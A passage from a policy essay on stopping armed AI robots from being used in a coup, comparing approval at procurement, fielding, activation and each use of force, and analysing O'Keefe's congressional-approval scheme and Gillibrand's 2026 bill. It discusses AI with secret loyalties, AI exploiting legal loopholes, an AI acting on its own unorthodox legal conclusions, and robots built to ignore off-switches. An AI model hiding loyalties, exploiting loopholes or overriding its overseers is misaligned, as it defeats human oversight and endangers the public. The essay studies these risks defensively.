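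O'Keefe and colleagues have a similar worry about lower courts, where a single judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following system at once. They suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. This would make it harder for a plotter to pick a friendly judge, but it would still put a very small group in control of an army.

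The robots could interpret the text for themselves. No official or judge would then control the interpretation, but the robots might act on a loophole. Emptying a building can be a way of protecting it, so a literal reading might allow the order even though it defeats the purpose of parliament's vote. Developers could train the robots to reject unreasonable readings, but they would then have to decide what counts as unreasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that an AI might reach radically unorthodox legal conclusions and act on them. For example, it might decide that the president's whole emergency declaration was void and stop defending the border.

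Forethought doesn't choose between the three. It most firmly recommends putting enormous effort into finding difficult cases, including absurd ones, and testing both the models and their specifications on them. For the parliament order, testers could change one fact at a time, such as whether the bomb threat is real, whether the lawyers agree, or whether the vote has already taken place. They should probably also split the order among several units, so that one closes the roads, another cuts off the electricity and a third checks identity cards at the door. Each instruction might look lawful to the unit that receives it, even though together they would stop parliament from voting.

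### Lawful loopholes and outside approval

O'Keefe has since acknowledged a problem that better interpretation would not solve. In his 2026 article, he writes that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI will be good at finding them. A law-following system is free to exploit these loopholes because they "remain legal by definition". *Superintelligence and Law* quotes a similar warning that an AI told to make as much money as it legally could might find tricks that no human would understand or even notice. An AI told to keep a president in power by every legal means might find similar tricks in election law and emergency powers.

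O'Keefe gives the example of an AI system that combines information the government has lawfully collected, finds thousands of unnoticed crimes, and recommends whom to prosecute. A malicious government could use it against political opponents and ignore crimes by its allies. The defendants would find it hard to prove that prosecutors had singled them out, even though many other people had done the same things.

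Congress could try to close each gap with a new law, but it can't foresee them all. O'Keefe therefore wants the executive to get Congress's approval for particular AI systems before using them in its most easily abused functions. He argues that assessing one proposed system is much easier than writing rules for every system in advance. Legislators could also reject a system for reasons that would not work well as a statute, such as doubts about how it would behave in grey areas. Senators at a confirmation hearing similarly consider a nominee's character as well as formal qualifications.

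Approval of this kind would come long before an order to clear parliament. Legislators could ask to see how the robots would respond to such an order, and refuse consent if the response worried them. They would still have to trust that the robots would behave the same way in a real emergency.

If the order itself required approval from parliament or a court, the robots would only need to check whether that approval had been given, not whether the president's lawyers were right. Without approval they would stay outside, even if gunmen had taken the members hostage and the president's reasons were genuine.

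## At which stage should approval be required?

A law could require outside approval when a government buys a weapon (procurement), when it hands the tested weapon to its troops (fielding), when a commander releases the weapon for a particular mission or area (activation), or each time the weapon uses force. Approvers at the early stages have weeks or months but can only guess what the weapon will do later. At the last stage, they can see the target but may have only seconds to decide. Activation is probably the most useful stage for preventing a coup, though it depends heavily on earlier decisions.

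Suppose a country buys 600 armed patrol robots to guard a disputed border. Three years later, its president loses an election and orders the robots to surround parliament.

### Procurement

Germany's parliament has an unusually direct say in what the armed forces buy. By long-standing practice, the defence ministry needs the consent of the Bundestag's budget committee before it signs a contract worth more than €25 million. The committee sees the price, quantity and supplier, and can attach conditions.

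The committee has already used this power over drones. In 2018 it approved the lease of Heron TP drones from Israel. These drones can carry missiles, but the deal left the missiles out so that parliament could debate them separately. In December 2020 the Social Democrats refused to support arming the drones, although they belonged to the governing coalition. The committee released money for the missiles only in April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

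So a committee where the governing parties hold a majority can still delay a weapon if one of those parties objects. But the committee could delay the missiles because they are a separate and expensive purchase. A software update that let a patrol robot fire without an operator might cost far less than €25 million, and the ministry would then have no contract that it had to bring to the committee.

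A threshold also gives officials a reason to split purchases. At €100,000 per robot, the border fleet would cost €60 million and need the committee's consent, but if officials split it into three contracts for 200 robots each, every contract would cost €20 million and none would need consent. Auditors might notice that the three contracts were really one purchase.

For the patrol robots, a committee like this could insist on a remote off-switch, several suppliers, or a lock that disables the robots outside the border region. It could also read the model specification and reject a fleet built to obey the president even when he breaks the law. Any later approver would find it harder to demand hardware changes.

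Besides its five-second rule, ARI wants the US Congress to require certification of military AI before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" listing the gaps in its training data, its known failures, and the uses for which it is not certified. ARI wants certification this early because a weapons programme soon acquires supporters and units that depend on it, which makes new limits harder to impose. A card could list crowd control in the capital as an uncertified use. That would help an honest commander and give Congress something to cite, but it wouldn't physically prevent robots from being used there.

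The main weakness of approval at this stage is that the committee can't know who will command the robots in three years, or for what purpose. It agreed to a border force, but the president could use the same 600 armed robots just as effectively in a city.

Institutions may also have fewer large, distinct purchases to vote on. The Pentagon's new office for unmanned systems is to test a buying process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If an army buys robots in small batches and changes the design between them, approval of the first batch gives little assurance about later ones.

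### Fielding

The United States has its most detailed check on autonomous weapons at this stage. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. The 2023 version works like this:

1. Officials first decide whether a weapon needs a senior review. In general it does if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. Weapons whose operators choose the targets are exempt, and so are some supervised systems that protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden attacks.
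2. Before formal development starts, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They consider whether the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and whether the testing plans are good enough.
3. Before fielding, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the research chief. They now have test results, and they also look at training, operating procedures and the legal review.
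4. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review.
5. A large enough change to an approved weapon's software, mission or operating environment can require a new review.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop" (CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*). CSIS wrote this before the directive was rewritten, but it still holds because, according to the Pentagon's announcement, the rewrite left the core of the policy unchanged (Garamone 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The rewrite added a flowchart for officials and a working group to help with reviews, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits on development.

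All of this is internal approval. The Senate confirms the officials who sign, but the president chooses them and can dismiss them. The deputy secretary, who can waive the review, is in the same position. (O'Keefe's proposal that Congress approve particular deployments would bring in an outside institution.)

The border robots might not need a senior review, because the fleet falls under the exemption if an operator at a screen picks every target. But a handful of loyal operators could pick the targets for 600 robots during a coup. Moving the fleet from a border to a capital might count as a change of mission that requires a new review, but the president's own officials would decide whether it did.

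Reviewers at this stage can test a finished machine for secret loyalties, try out unlawful orders and check that the off-switch works, which a budget committee looking at a contract can't do. But they are approving only the current version, and the army may install new software a month later. The Government Accountability Office recently surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps teach the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the answers suggest that some systems may not be examined closely again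 after they are fielded.

### The 2026 revision of the directive

President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026. His memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and required it to review the text every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September. The government had still not published a new version in late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua summary of Washington Post reporting. The 2023 version was still the latest public text, and nobody outside the government could tell what the revision would change.

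Outside experts have mostly argued about definitions. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of "autonomous weapon system", while Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a more modest update. A better definition could subject more weapons to senior review, but the reviewers would still answer to the president.

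Another aim of the memorandum, which may matter more for coups, is for military AI to respect operational authorities and the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). That could stop a rogue colonel from taking over a fleet, but the president is at the top of the chain. If developers ranked obedience to the chain of command above obedience to the law, they would be building singular loyalty into the AI.

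Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to speed up approval of weapons that bring down drones, under a memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and allows interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some of these details may have changed. Counter-drone weapons would be of little use in a coup, and troops under drone attack need them quickly. But if the same deadlines applied to armed patrol robots, reviewers would have little time to find a hidden loyalty.

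The Pentagon also wants a single Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes by October 2027. Vincent (2026) writes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command of this kind needs a statute, but quotes the memo as saying that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the legislation. According to National Law Review, however, the president could create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although its budget and buying powers may need legislation. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the commander. This is real outside approval of the commander, who could then receive many kinds of robots that no outside body had examined.

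### Activation

Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 is also a useful model for approving activation. The government needs the Bundestag's consent before it sends armed forces into an armed operation abroad. The request must state the mission, the area, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, and the expected length and cost. If danger is imminent, the government may act first and ask afterwards, but it must end the operation if parliament refuses. The Bundestag can later withdraw its consent.

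A similar law for the patrol robots might let parliament release "up to 600 robots, within 20 kilometres of the eastern border, for 12 months". The troops could then respond to an attack on the border without waiting for further approval. The consent would not cover an order to go to the capital, so the president would have to ask parliament again. By then parliament would know far more than the budget committee did three years earlier, including where the robots were going and who had lost the election.

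The German act would need two changes to work this way. It applies when soldiers are involved in an armed operation or are likely to be, so a government might argue that it doesn't cover robots supervised from a barracks at home. It also covers only operations abroad. Inside the country, the constitution allows the government to use troops against organized armed insurgents under narrow conditions, and the troops must stop if either chamber of parliament demands it. Parliament therefore has to approve missions abroad in advance, but can only stop a domestic deployment after it has begun. To prevent a coup, it would make more sense to require advance approval at home.

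Approvers at this stage depend on what the executive tells them. The president could describe the move to the capital as protection against terrorists, and parliament might have only a few hours to check whether that was true. Like Colonel Kim in Seoul, lawmakers could treat the lack of a clear answer as a reason to refuse, as long as the robots stayed off until they agreed.

Activation rules are weaker against abuse inside the approved area. If the president ordered the robots to shoot protesters in a border town, the shooting would still take place within the approved 20 kilometres of the border and the approved 12 months. Parliament could forbid such missions when it gave its consent, but a person or software would then have to recognize them.

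### Each use of force

ARI's five-second window is the most specific proposal for this last stage. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. One of the two works it cites for this is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, so the figures may not apply well to a person deciding whether to kill someone.

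Two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both with a human formally in charge, explain why ARI wants a minimum. In the first, the operator of a Patriot air-defence battery had less than ten seconds before the battery shot down a friendly Tornado jet. The Army then kept its launchers on standby so that a person would have to take an extra step before firing. In the second, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically.

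The accidents also cast some doubt on the five-second minimum. ARI says that five seconds makes judgment possible and that operators also need training and well-designed screens. But it also writes that an operator with ten seconds or less can't take in a machine's recommendation and override it.

Commanders who waived the rule would have to notify Congress. Notification might expose a pattern of abuse, but it wouldn't stop an individual shot. An outside institution couldn't realistically approve each shot either. If the patrol robots came under attack and proposed 120 targets in a minute, ten operators could spend at most five seconds on each to keep up. A court that spent ten minutes on each request would need 20 hours.

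Some critics think that approval of each strike comes too late, even when there is time for it. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time a human is asked for permission to fire, the AI system has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. The human then chooses from the machine's short list. Requiring approval at each earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

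The essay proposes building human choices into the software beforehand. In this model, a system's behaviour ranges from slow-changing elements, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, to quick reactions to events. A weighting function sets how strongly each affects what the system does. The slow elements keep their influence throughout a mission, while the weights strengthen or weaken the quick reactions as conditions change. The essay presents this as a concept and reports no test of it.

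The criticism seems right, and it applies to coups as well as to targeting errors. The proposed remedy is riskier, because whoever sets the weights controls every later decision. If the commander whose intent goes into the software is planning a coup, the system will carry out that intent efficiently. Early human choices protect against a coup only if people the commander can't dismiss make some of them.

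The US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) reaches a similar view by a different argument in *The End of the Loop*. He argues that "human in the loop" can mean almost anything, depending on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but is only supervising if the loop covers just speed and distance. He would replace the phrase with a standard of meaningful human control that applies at several stages of an AI system's development and use. His standard concerns control by the Defense Department, so it doesn't settle who else should consent. But his argument suggests that an approval law should name the exact act that needs consent, such as moving more than 20 robots into the capital, rather than promise that a human will be "involved".

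Governments also seem to be moving away from human approval of each strike. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. At United Nations talks in September, the United States and Russia got negotiators to remove a requirement that a person verify an AI-selected target before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*.

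Even a strict rule might not help the imaginary parliament. The president wants 600 robots around the building, and a rule that covers only lethal force would not stop them from blocking the doors, which they can do without firing a shot.

### The four stages compared

The times in the table are rough estimates for the patrol-robot example.

| Stage | What the approver can know | Time to decide | Abuse it can stop | What it misses |
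|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Price, numbers, suppliers, planned rules and safeguards | Weeks to months | An oversized fleet; one with no off-switch; one openly built to obey a single person | Later changes of purpose, cheap software updates, split contracts |
| Fielding | Test results, training, operating procedures | Weeks to months, less with a waiver | Unreliable robots; some secret loyalties | New software and unlawful orders after the review |
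| Activation | Place, number of robots, duration and stated mission | Hours to weeks | Sending a border force to the capital | False descriptions of the mission; abuse inside the approved area |
| Each use of force | The target and the immediate surroundings | Seconds to minutes | Some mistaken or plainly unlawful attacks | Cordons and threats; earlier choices that narrowed the options |

### Is a veto at activation the best balance?

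One compromise would leave commanders free to use robots in foreign wars, but let a legislature or court veto activating them in certain places, such as the capital, or for certain missions, such as crowd control. This would target the robots' most dangerous use and would barely hinder the army in an ordinary war. Activation is probably the right stage to require approval, but a veto is too weak and a limit based on missions is too easy to evade.

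A veto works only if it comes in time. In Seoul, 154 minutes passed between the declaration of martial law and the vote against it. Patrol robots moving at 25 kilometres an hour would cover about 64 kilometres in that time, so robots based closer than that could reach parliament before lawmakers as fast as Seoul's had voted. If the robots needed approval before being deployed, lawmakers wouldn't have to hold a vote before the robots arrived.

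Limits on territory look more reliable than limits on missions. A robot can check its position fairly easily, although an attacker might feed it a false signal or change its map. Checking the purpose of an order would be much harder, because a president who needed consent for "crowd control" could give the mission another name.

A territorial rule would also have to cover robots that are already in the capital for a good reason. For example, parliament might let 50 of them guard embassies, but even that could be too many, since very small forces have carried out coups. The consent would need a low limit on numbers and an expiry date. The robots would switch off on that date unless parliament renewed its consent, so a president could not keep them running by delaying a vote.

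Approval at activation only works if the earlier stages prepare for it. The purchase contract has to require robots that can't operate in the capital without outside consent, and someone independent has to test that lock before the troops receive them. Otherwise a commander can switch the robots on and argue about the law later. Like Forethought's off-switch, the lock would have to work even if the robot's AI tried to ignore it. The legislature wouldn't necessarily have to vote separately at each of the three stages (purchase, fielding and activation).

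Emergencies are the hardest case. A coup plotter could exploit a German-style exception for imminent danger by claiming that terrorists were about to attack parliament. A narrower exception could cover only weapons that intercept missiles or drones, which would be of little use against a crowd. But if enemy troops landed in the capital while lawmakers were too scattered to give approval, most of the patrol robots there would stay off.

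How much this matters depends on geography. A country with an ocean between itself and its enemies could probably safely keep its capital almost free of armed robots. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from North Korea, so South Korea might need robots ready to defend the city within minutes. Even robots sent from the border could reach the National Assembly in about two hours, less time than lawmakers took to vote against martial law in 2024.

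## How could a legislature approve individual AI deployments?

O'Keefe's plan for congressional approval, published in May 2026, would require a new law for each advanced AI system that the US government wants to use in an easily abused function. The president would describe the system, Congress would negotiate over it, and using it would stay illegal until a bill approving it became law. He compares this to Senate confirmation, which concentrates on senior officials because senators can't vet every federal employee. But a single AI system might one day do the work of a whole department, and its design would then matter at least as much as the choice of the person in charge.

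### From ban to approval

The process would work like this:

1. Congress lists the government functions that need extra protection, which O'Keefe calls Protected Use Cases. His candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and domestic military deployments. Many federal agencies do none of these things and could carry on as before.
2. Congress bans AI in those functions unless a statute explicitly allows it. The model is the Posse Comitatus Act, which stops regular troops from enforcing the law at home without express authority from Congress or the Constitution.
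3. The law makes two standing exceptions. One is for kinds of AI that seem unlikely to threaten liberty, such as "narrow" systems built for limited tasks. The other is for development and testing, because an agency can't describe a system to Congress if it may not build one.
4. An agency develops a prototype with generous funding, which helps to attract companies that might otherwise fear a rejection. Its officials brief the relevant committees and ask which tests they want to see.
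5. The president sends Congress a detailed plan. It describes the AI models, the safeguards and the test results, and it states who may use the system and for what.
6. Congress negotiates and amends the plan. It can start with a small deployment, demand regular reports, set an expiry date and list which later modifications it allows.
7. Both chambers pass an ordinary bill, and the president signs it. The approved system becomes legal, while the ban continues to cover every other system.

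Officials who willfully broke the ban, and companies that willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has appropriated. The penalties for companies may matter most, because a president can dismiss an official who refuses to break the law but can't dismiss a supplier's engineers. However, the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would bring the criminal cases, so much of the deterrent would come from the chance that a later administration would prosecute.

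Under this scheme, a deployment would need the consent of the House, the Senate and the president. Courts and independent commissions would not approve deployments, and judges would hear cases about illegal ones only afterwards.

### Why the ban has to come first

A less drastic option is for Congress to let the president deploy any AI system but reserve the right to cancel a deployment. That right would be weak. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in INS v. Chadha (1983), Congress would have to pass a law to cancel a deployment, and the president could veto it. Overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

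Jagdish Rai Chadha stayed in the United States after his visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation under powers that Congress had given the attorney general. The same statute let either chamber of Congress overrule a suspension, and in December 1975 the House overruled six, including Chadha's. It did so without debate or a recorded vote, and most members had never seen the text.

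In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto". The majority held that the House had in effect made law, which Congress can do only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. The Constitution lets one chamber act alone in just four cases, one of which is the Senate's vote on appointments. So Congress couldn't give the Senate a confirmation vote on AI systems. It would have to approve them through ordinary legislation, as O'Keefe proposes.

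Justice Byron White, who dissented, thought the ruling left Congress with a bad choice between writing hopelessly detailed laws to cover every circumstance and handing its power to the executive. O'Keefe sees much the same dilemma with AI. His solution reverses the default, so that a new system needs a bill approving it. This legally gives each chamber the blocking power that White wanted to preserve. The president wants the system and so will sign the bill, but it must first win a majority in each chamber.

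Congress needs far fewer votes to stop a deployment under a default ban than to cancel one the president is determined to carry out. Cancelling it requires overriding a veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if all members vote. Under a default ban, a majority against the deployment in either chamber is enough to stop it. Usually 41 senators could also stop it by refusing to end debate.

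A vote on the Iran war in June 2026 showed how little a resolution can do without the president's signature. The House voted 215 to 208 and the Senate 50 to 48 to direct the president to withdraw US forces (Rimmer, 2026, *Senate votes to limit Trump's Iran war powers in rare rebuke*). They used a concurrent resolution, which never goes to the president. A White House official replied that such resolutions have "no force of law" and that the fighting had ended in April anyway. A Democratic aide in the House thought the resolution was binding and expected a legal dispute. The Senate vote was that chamber's tenth attempt and came almost four months after the war began (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution*).

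*Chadha* also makes an approval much easier to give than to take back. Suppose Congress approved a system indefinitely, then found officials abusing it. Withdrawing the approval would take a new law, which the president could veto. A sunset clause avoids this because the approval ends on a fixed date, and the president must then win over both chambers again. O'Keefe recommends generous use of sunset clauses in particularly risky cases, but they probably belong in nearly every approval.

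He also suggests that an approval could become void if the agency broke any of the required safeguards. If Congress let a committee end the approval by declaring that the agency had broken a safeguard, courts would probably treat this as another legislative veto. A safer law would name an event that a judge can verify, such as the agency failing to hand over its logs for 30 days.

### The record on arms sales

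Congress has spent half a century trying to control foreign arms sales through a right to disapprove. A 1974 law let it block a large sale by concurrent resolution. After *Chadha*, Congress had to replace the concurrent resolution in 1986 with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Members had introduced 274 resolutions of both kinds by May 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022). Only one became law, and it led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan. The service reports that no joint resolution of disapproval has ever blocked a sale.

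Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when Reagan wanted to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted 73 to 22 against the sale and the House voted 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him, with 66. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) reports that he dropped the most controversial item, the shoulder-fired Stingers, but the sale of the other missiles went ahead. If the sale had required congressional approval, the first Senate vote would have blocked it.

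The right to disapprove still gives lawmakers some influence. The State Department tells two committees about major arms sales before the formal notice, and it generally waits if a member objects. Such objections have changed the timing and contents of some sales, and may have kept others from reaching the formal stage. But the department can legally go ahead despite an objection.

The president can also skip the review by declaring an emergency. The administration did this in March 2026 for a sale of nearly $660 million to Israel, according to Responsible Statecraft. Al-Monitor's *US fast-tracks $16.5B arms sales to UAE, Jordan, Kuwait amid Iran attacks* (2026) reports that it did so again later that month for sales worth more than $16.5 billion to the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Jordan. Reuters' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6bn* reports another $8.6 billion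 in May, bringing the total to more than $25 billion in about two months. These countries were in or near a war, but Responsible Statecraft notes that many of the weapons in such deals did not exist yet.

| | Right to disapprove, as with arms sales | Requirement to approve, as O'Keefe proposes |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | The sale goes ahead | The AI system stays illegal |
| Votes needed to stop a determined president | Two-thirds of both chambers | A majority of either chamber, or usually 41 senators |
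| Effect of a presidential veto | Saves the sale | Blocks the president's own plan, unless Congress overrides it |
| Emergencies | The president can waive the review | No general exception |

Congress would probably face pressure to add an emergency exception to the AI ban. If it copied the exception for arms sales, the president could deploy any system by declaring that he needed it immediately, and Congress would again need two-thirds of both chambers to stop him.

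Congress has already used the stronger rule, an approval requirement, elsewhere in American law, at least where its own control of money was at stake. White's Supreme Court dissent mentions a 1974 compromise under which the president needs Congress to pass a law before he can permanently cancel spending it has appropriated.

### An AI that chooses whom to investigate

Suppose the Justice Department wants the crime-finding AI from O'Keefe's example. It would combine purchased data, camera footage, mortgage applications and intelligence reports, and recommend people for investigation. This system would need approval because it would do the work of many investigators in a protected function. A program that only read number plates might count as narrow AI and need no vote.

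The department first builds a prototype and tries it on closed cases. The law has to define "testing" strictly, because if agents could open an investigation based on a test result, the department could use the system for years while calling it a trial.

The committees ask for a test of political bias. Engineers take 10,000 records and make two copies of each, identical except that one shows donations to the president's party and the other to the opposition. The system flags 200 people in the first set and 240 in the opposition set. The donations therefore seem to be affecting the result, and the committees can send the system back. Passing would be less informative, because the system might still guess people's politics from their address or what they read.

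After the department fixes the fault, the president submits a plan that covers all federal crimes and every field office, with no end date. Congress narrows it to health-care fraud above $1 million and 200 named investigators. It also removes the intelligence reports, requires a human prosecutor to sign every warrant application, and limits the approval to 18 months. The president signs the bill.

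A year later, shortly before an election, the attorney general tells the investigators to run the system on the opposition's donors and look for campaign-finance offences. The approval doesn't cover campaign finance, so the default ban applies. Both the investigators and the supplier can see that the order is illegal without anyone having to prove political persecution.

Abuse within the approved area would be harder to catch. Suppose the system, without political bias, flags 1,000 people for health-care fraud, 300 of whom are opposition donors. Officials have time to investigate only 100 of them and choose 80 opposition donors, when a random choice would include about 30. Each investigation might be lawful. Congress would notice only if it had required reports on whom officials investigated as well as whom the AI flagged.

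A general rule could work alongside this kind of approval. The HALO Act, one of several bills now before Congress, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to profile people solely for constitutionally protected activities, according to MeriTalk. Someone would still have to check whether a particular system complies, and the test with the 10,000 records might show this.

### Could Congress do the job?

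O'Keefe regards gridlock as perhaps the most compelling objection, because the scheme depends on a Congress that struggles to pass even routine bills. He replies that letting AI transform the executive branch without much stronger oversight would be worse. He also points out that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in major defence purchases.

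Congress can decide detailed questions, but it may not decide them in time. In April 2026 the Senate rejected a resolution to block the sale of $295 million worth of bulldozers to the Israeli military. According to Business Standard's *US Senate rejects measures on limiting Trump's war powers for 4th time*, 59 senators voted against the resolution. If the sale had needed an ordinary law, those 59 votes would have been one short of the 60 normally required to end debate. A bill to approve a useful AI system could fail the same way, even with a clear majority in favour.

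Congress could guarantee a prompt vote on each AI deployment plan. The law on arms sales already limits Senate debate on a disapproval resolution to 10 hours, and a similar limit for AI plans would let a simple majority approve them. But 41 senators could then no longer block a dangerous system, and their ability to do so might be the only real check when the president's party controls both chambers.

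Voting on each deployment could also give a legislature too much work. According to White's dissent in *Chadha*, Congress began in 1948 to require its own approval before the government could suspend a deportation. By 1949 a House committee had concluded that the rule was "not workable" and would get in the way of other legislation. Because of the workload, Congress later went back to letting suspensions stand unless it objected. There would be far fewer AI systems than deportation cases, at least at first, and one bill could approve several.

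Few legislators could judge whether the bias test was good. O'Keefe therefore proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, which he calls CAIRO for now. It would partly revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technologies until Congress stopped funding it. He doesn't want Congress to rely on the executive's AI experts, because they work for the branch asking for approval.

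The office would have separate staffs for the majority and the minority, plus some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the rules would protect the minority's share. Staff could run their own tests but would rely heavily on tests by the executive and outside groups, so they would need to know how to recognize a bad test. Legislators could also try the prototypes themselves.

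Splitting the staff seems wise for this purpose. When the president's party has the majority, the majority's analysts may not look very hard for flaws, and the minority would have experts who want to find them. But Congress might get two contradictory reports on every system and vote along party lines anyway. O'Keefe himself doubts that the office would be enough to "wake Congress from its current slumber".

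**Secrecy.** A public law describing the fraud detector would help criminals avoid it, and the problem is worse for intelligence work. O'Keefe's office would have staff with security clearances and secure computers to analyze classified plans, but hundreds of legislators would still have to vote on them. Congress could put the limits on users and purposes in the public text and the technical details in a classified annex, as it already does with some intelligence legislation.

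The main alternative to legislative approval is notification. An article in Lawfare on national security AI points to the covert action statute, under which the president tells congressional leaders and the intelligence committees about a secret operation, generally before it starts. Notification is faster than approval and keeps the secret among fewer people, but it gives legislators no power to refuse.

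If Congress defines a Protected Use Case too narrowly, officials can work around it, and if the definition is too broad, it slows ordinary government. O'Keefe acknowledges this and leaves a full list of Protected Use Cases for later. He considers the definition of testing "a manageable legislative drafting task", which seems fair, but defining narrow AI looks harder. Face recognition does only one thing but could identify everyone at a protest, while an investigator might use a general-purpose chatbot only to correct the spelling in a report. The executive's lawyers would be the first to decide whether a system counted as narrow, and a court might not review their decision for years.

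The suggested list of cases needing approval does not include foreign combat. The president could build a robot army for wars abroad without asking Congress to approve its AI, and would need a law only to use it at home. By then he would already have the robots and people trained to run them. If he ordered them to the capital without that law, the ban on domestic use would give the operators a clear reason to refuse, but it wouldn't stop the robots. Congress would have to add robots built for foreign wars to the list before it could make their approval depend on a territorial lock, like the one for the patrol robots.

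## What approval rules have US lawmakers proposed?

A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026 would bar the Pentagon from fielding most fully autonomous weapons, at home or abroad, until Congress passed a law approving them. Other lawmakers have proposed milder measures that require human control of weapons, approval by Pentagon officials, or both. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill mostly follows the milder proposals. As of mid-November, the House and Senate had not agreed on a final text.

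### A law for each autonomous weapon

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* starts with a ban and then allows exceptions, much like O'Keefe's scheme:

1. The Defense Department may not develop, buy, field or use an autonomous weapon system.
2. Some weapons are exempt. They include weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, supervised systems that protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden attacks, and non-lethal devices used against equipment. The secretary of defence must certify that each exempt system has passed tests and a legal review, and must notify Congress 30 days before fielding it.
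3. For any other autonomous weapon, the secretary can send a request to the armed services committees. It must explain why a weapon under closer human control could not do the job, and state where, when and against what kinds of target the new one would operate.
4. A member of Congress has 30 days to introduce a joint resolution of approval, which becomes law in the same way as a bill. If the committee has not acted after 20 days, the resolution moves on without it. The Senate can debate it for at most 10 hours, and nobody can amend it.
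5. If both chambers pass the resolution and the president signs it, the department may field the weapon. The approval expires after three years unless Congress renews it.

The bill limits Senate debate, so 41 senators could not block a weapon. A president whose party narrowly controlled both chambers would therefore probably get most of what he asked for. The bill creates no similar fast track in the House, where the majority's leaders could keep a resolution from reaching a vote.

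The ban on amendments also gives Congress less influence than O'Keefe wants. If the secretary asked to use a weapon worldwide, Congress could not limit its use to the Pacific. It could only reject the request and hope for a narrower one.

This vote has no emergency waiver, even in wartime. A resolution could take 50 days to reach the Senate floor, with up to 30 days for introduction and 20 in committee. Congress could move much faster, but a committee chair could hold up an urgently needed weapon for almost three weeks.

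### Gaps in Gillibrand's text

The bill contradicts itself on what Congress would be approving. It requires the resolution to name the weapon and its authorized missions, but it also prescribes the resolution's exact wording, which identifies the weapon only by the date of the secretary's request. The details of the request would be in a classified annex.

Suppose the request covered the defence of Guam, and the president later sent the same weapons to Washington. If the law named Guam, any soldier or supplier could see that the order was illegal. If the law gave only a date, they might need a security clearance to find out. Congress could easily fix this by letting the resolution state the mission and area publicly.

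The bill also leaves unclear how the department would build a weapon to show Congress. The ban covers development, and the bill has no general exception for prototypes like the one in O'Keefe's scheme. The secretary can request permission to develop a weapon, but the prescribed resolution approves only its "operational deployment".

The exemption for weapons whose operators select the targets matters more for coups. The *Section-by-Section Analysis* from Gillibrand's office (2026) says the bill takes its distinction between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Under the bill's definition, a weapon is still semi-autonomous if its software finds, tracks and ranks possible targets and times the shots, as long as an operator selects the targets.

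If the US Army owned the 600 patrol robots from the earlier example, they would therefore not need a vote in Congress, and they might not need the directive's senior review either. They would still need an approved area of operation, but the department would choose it.

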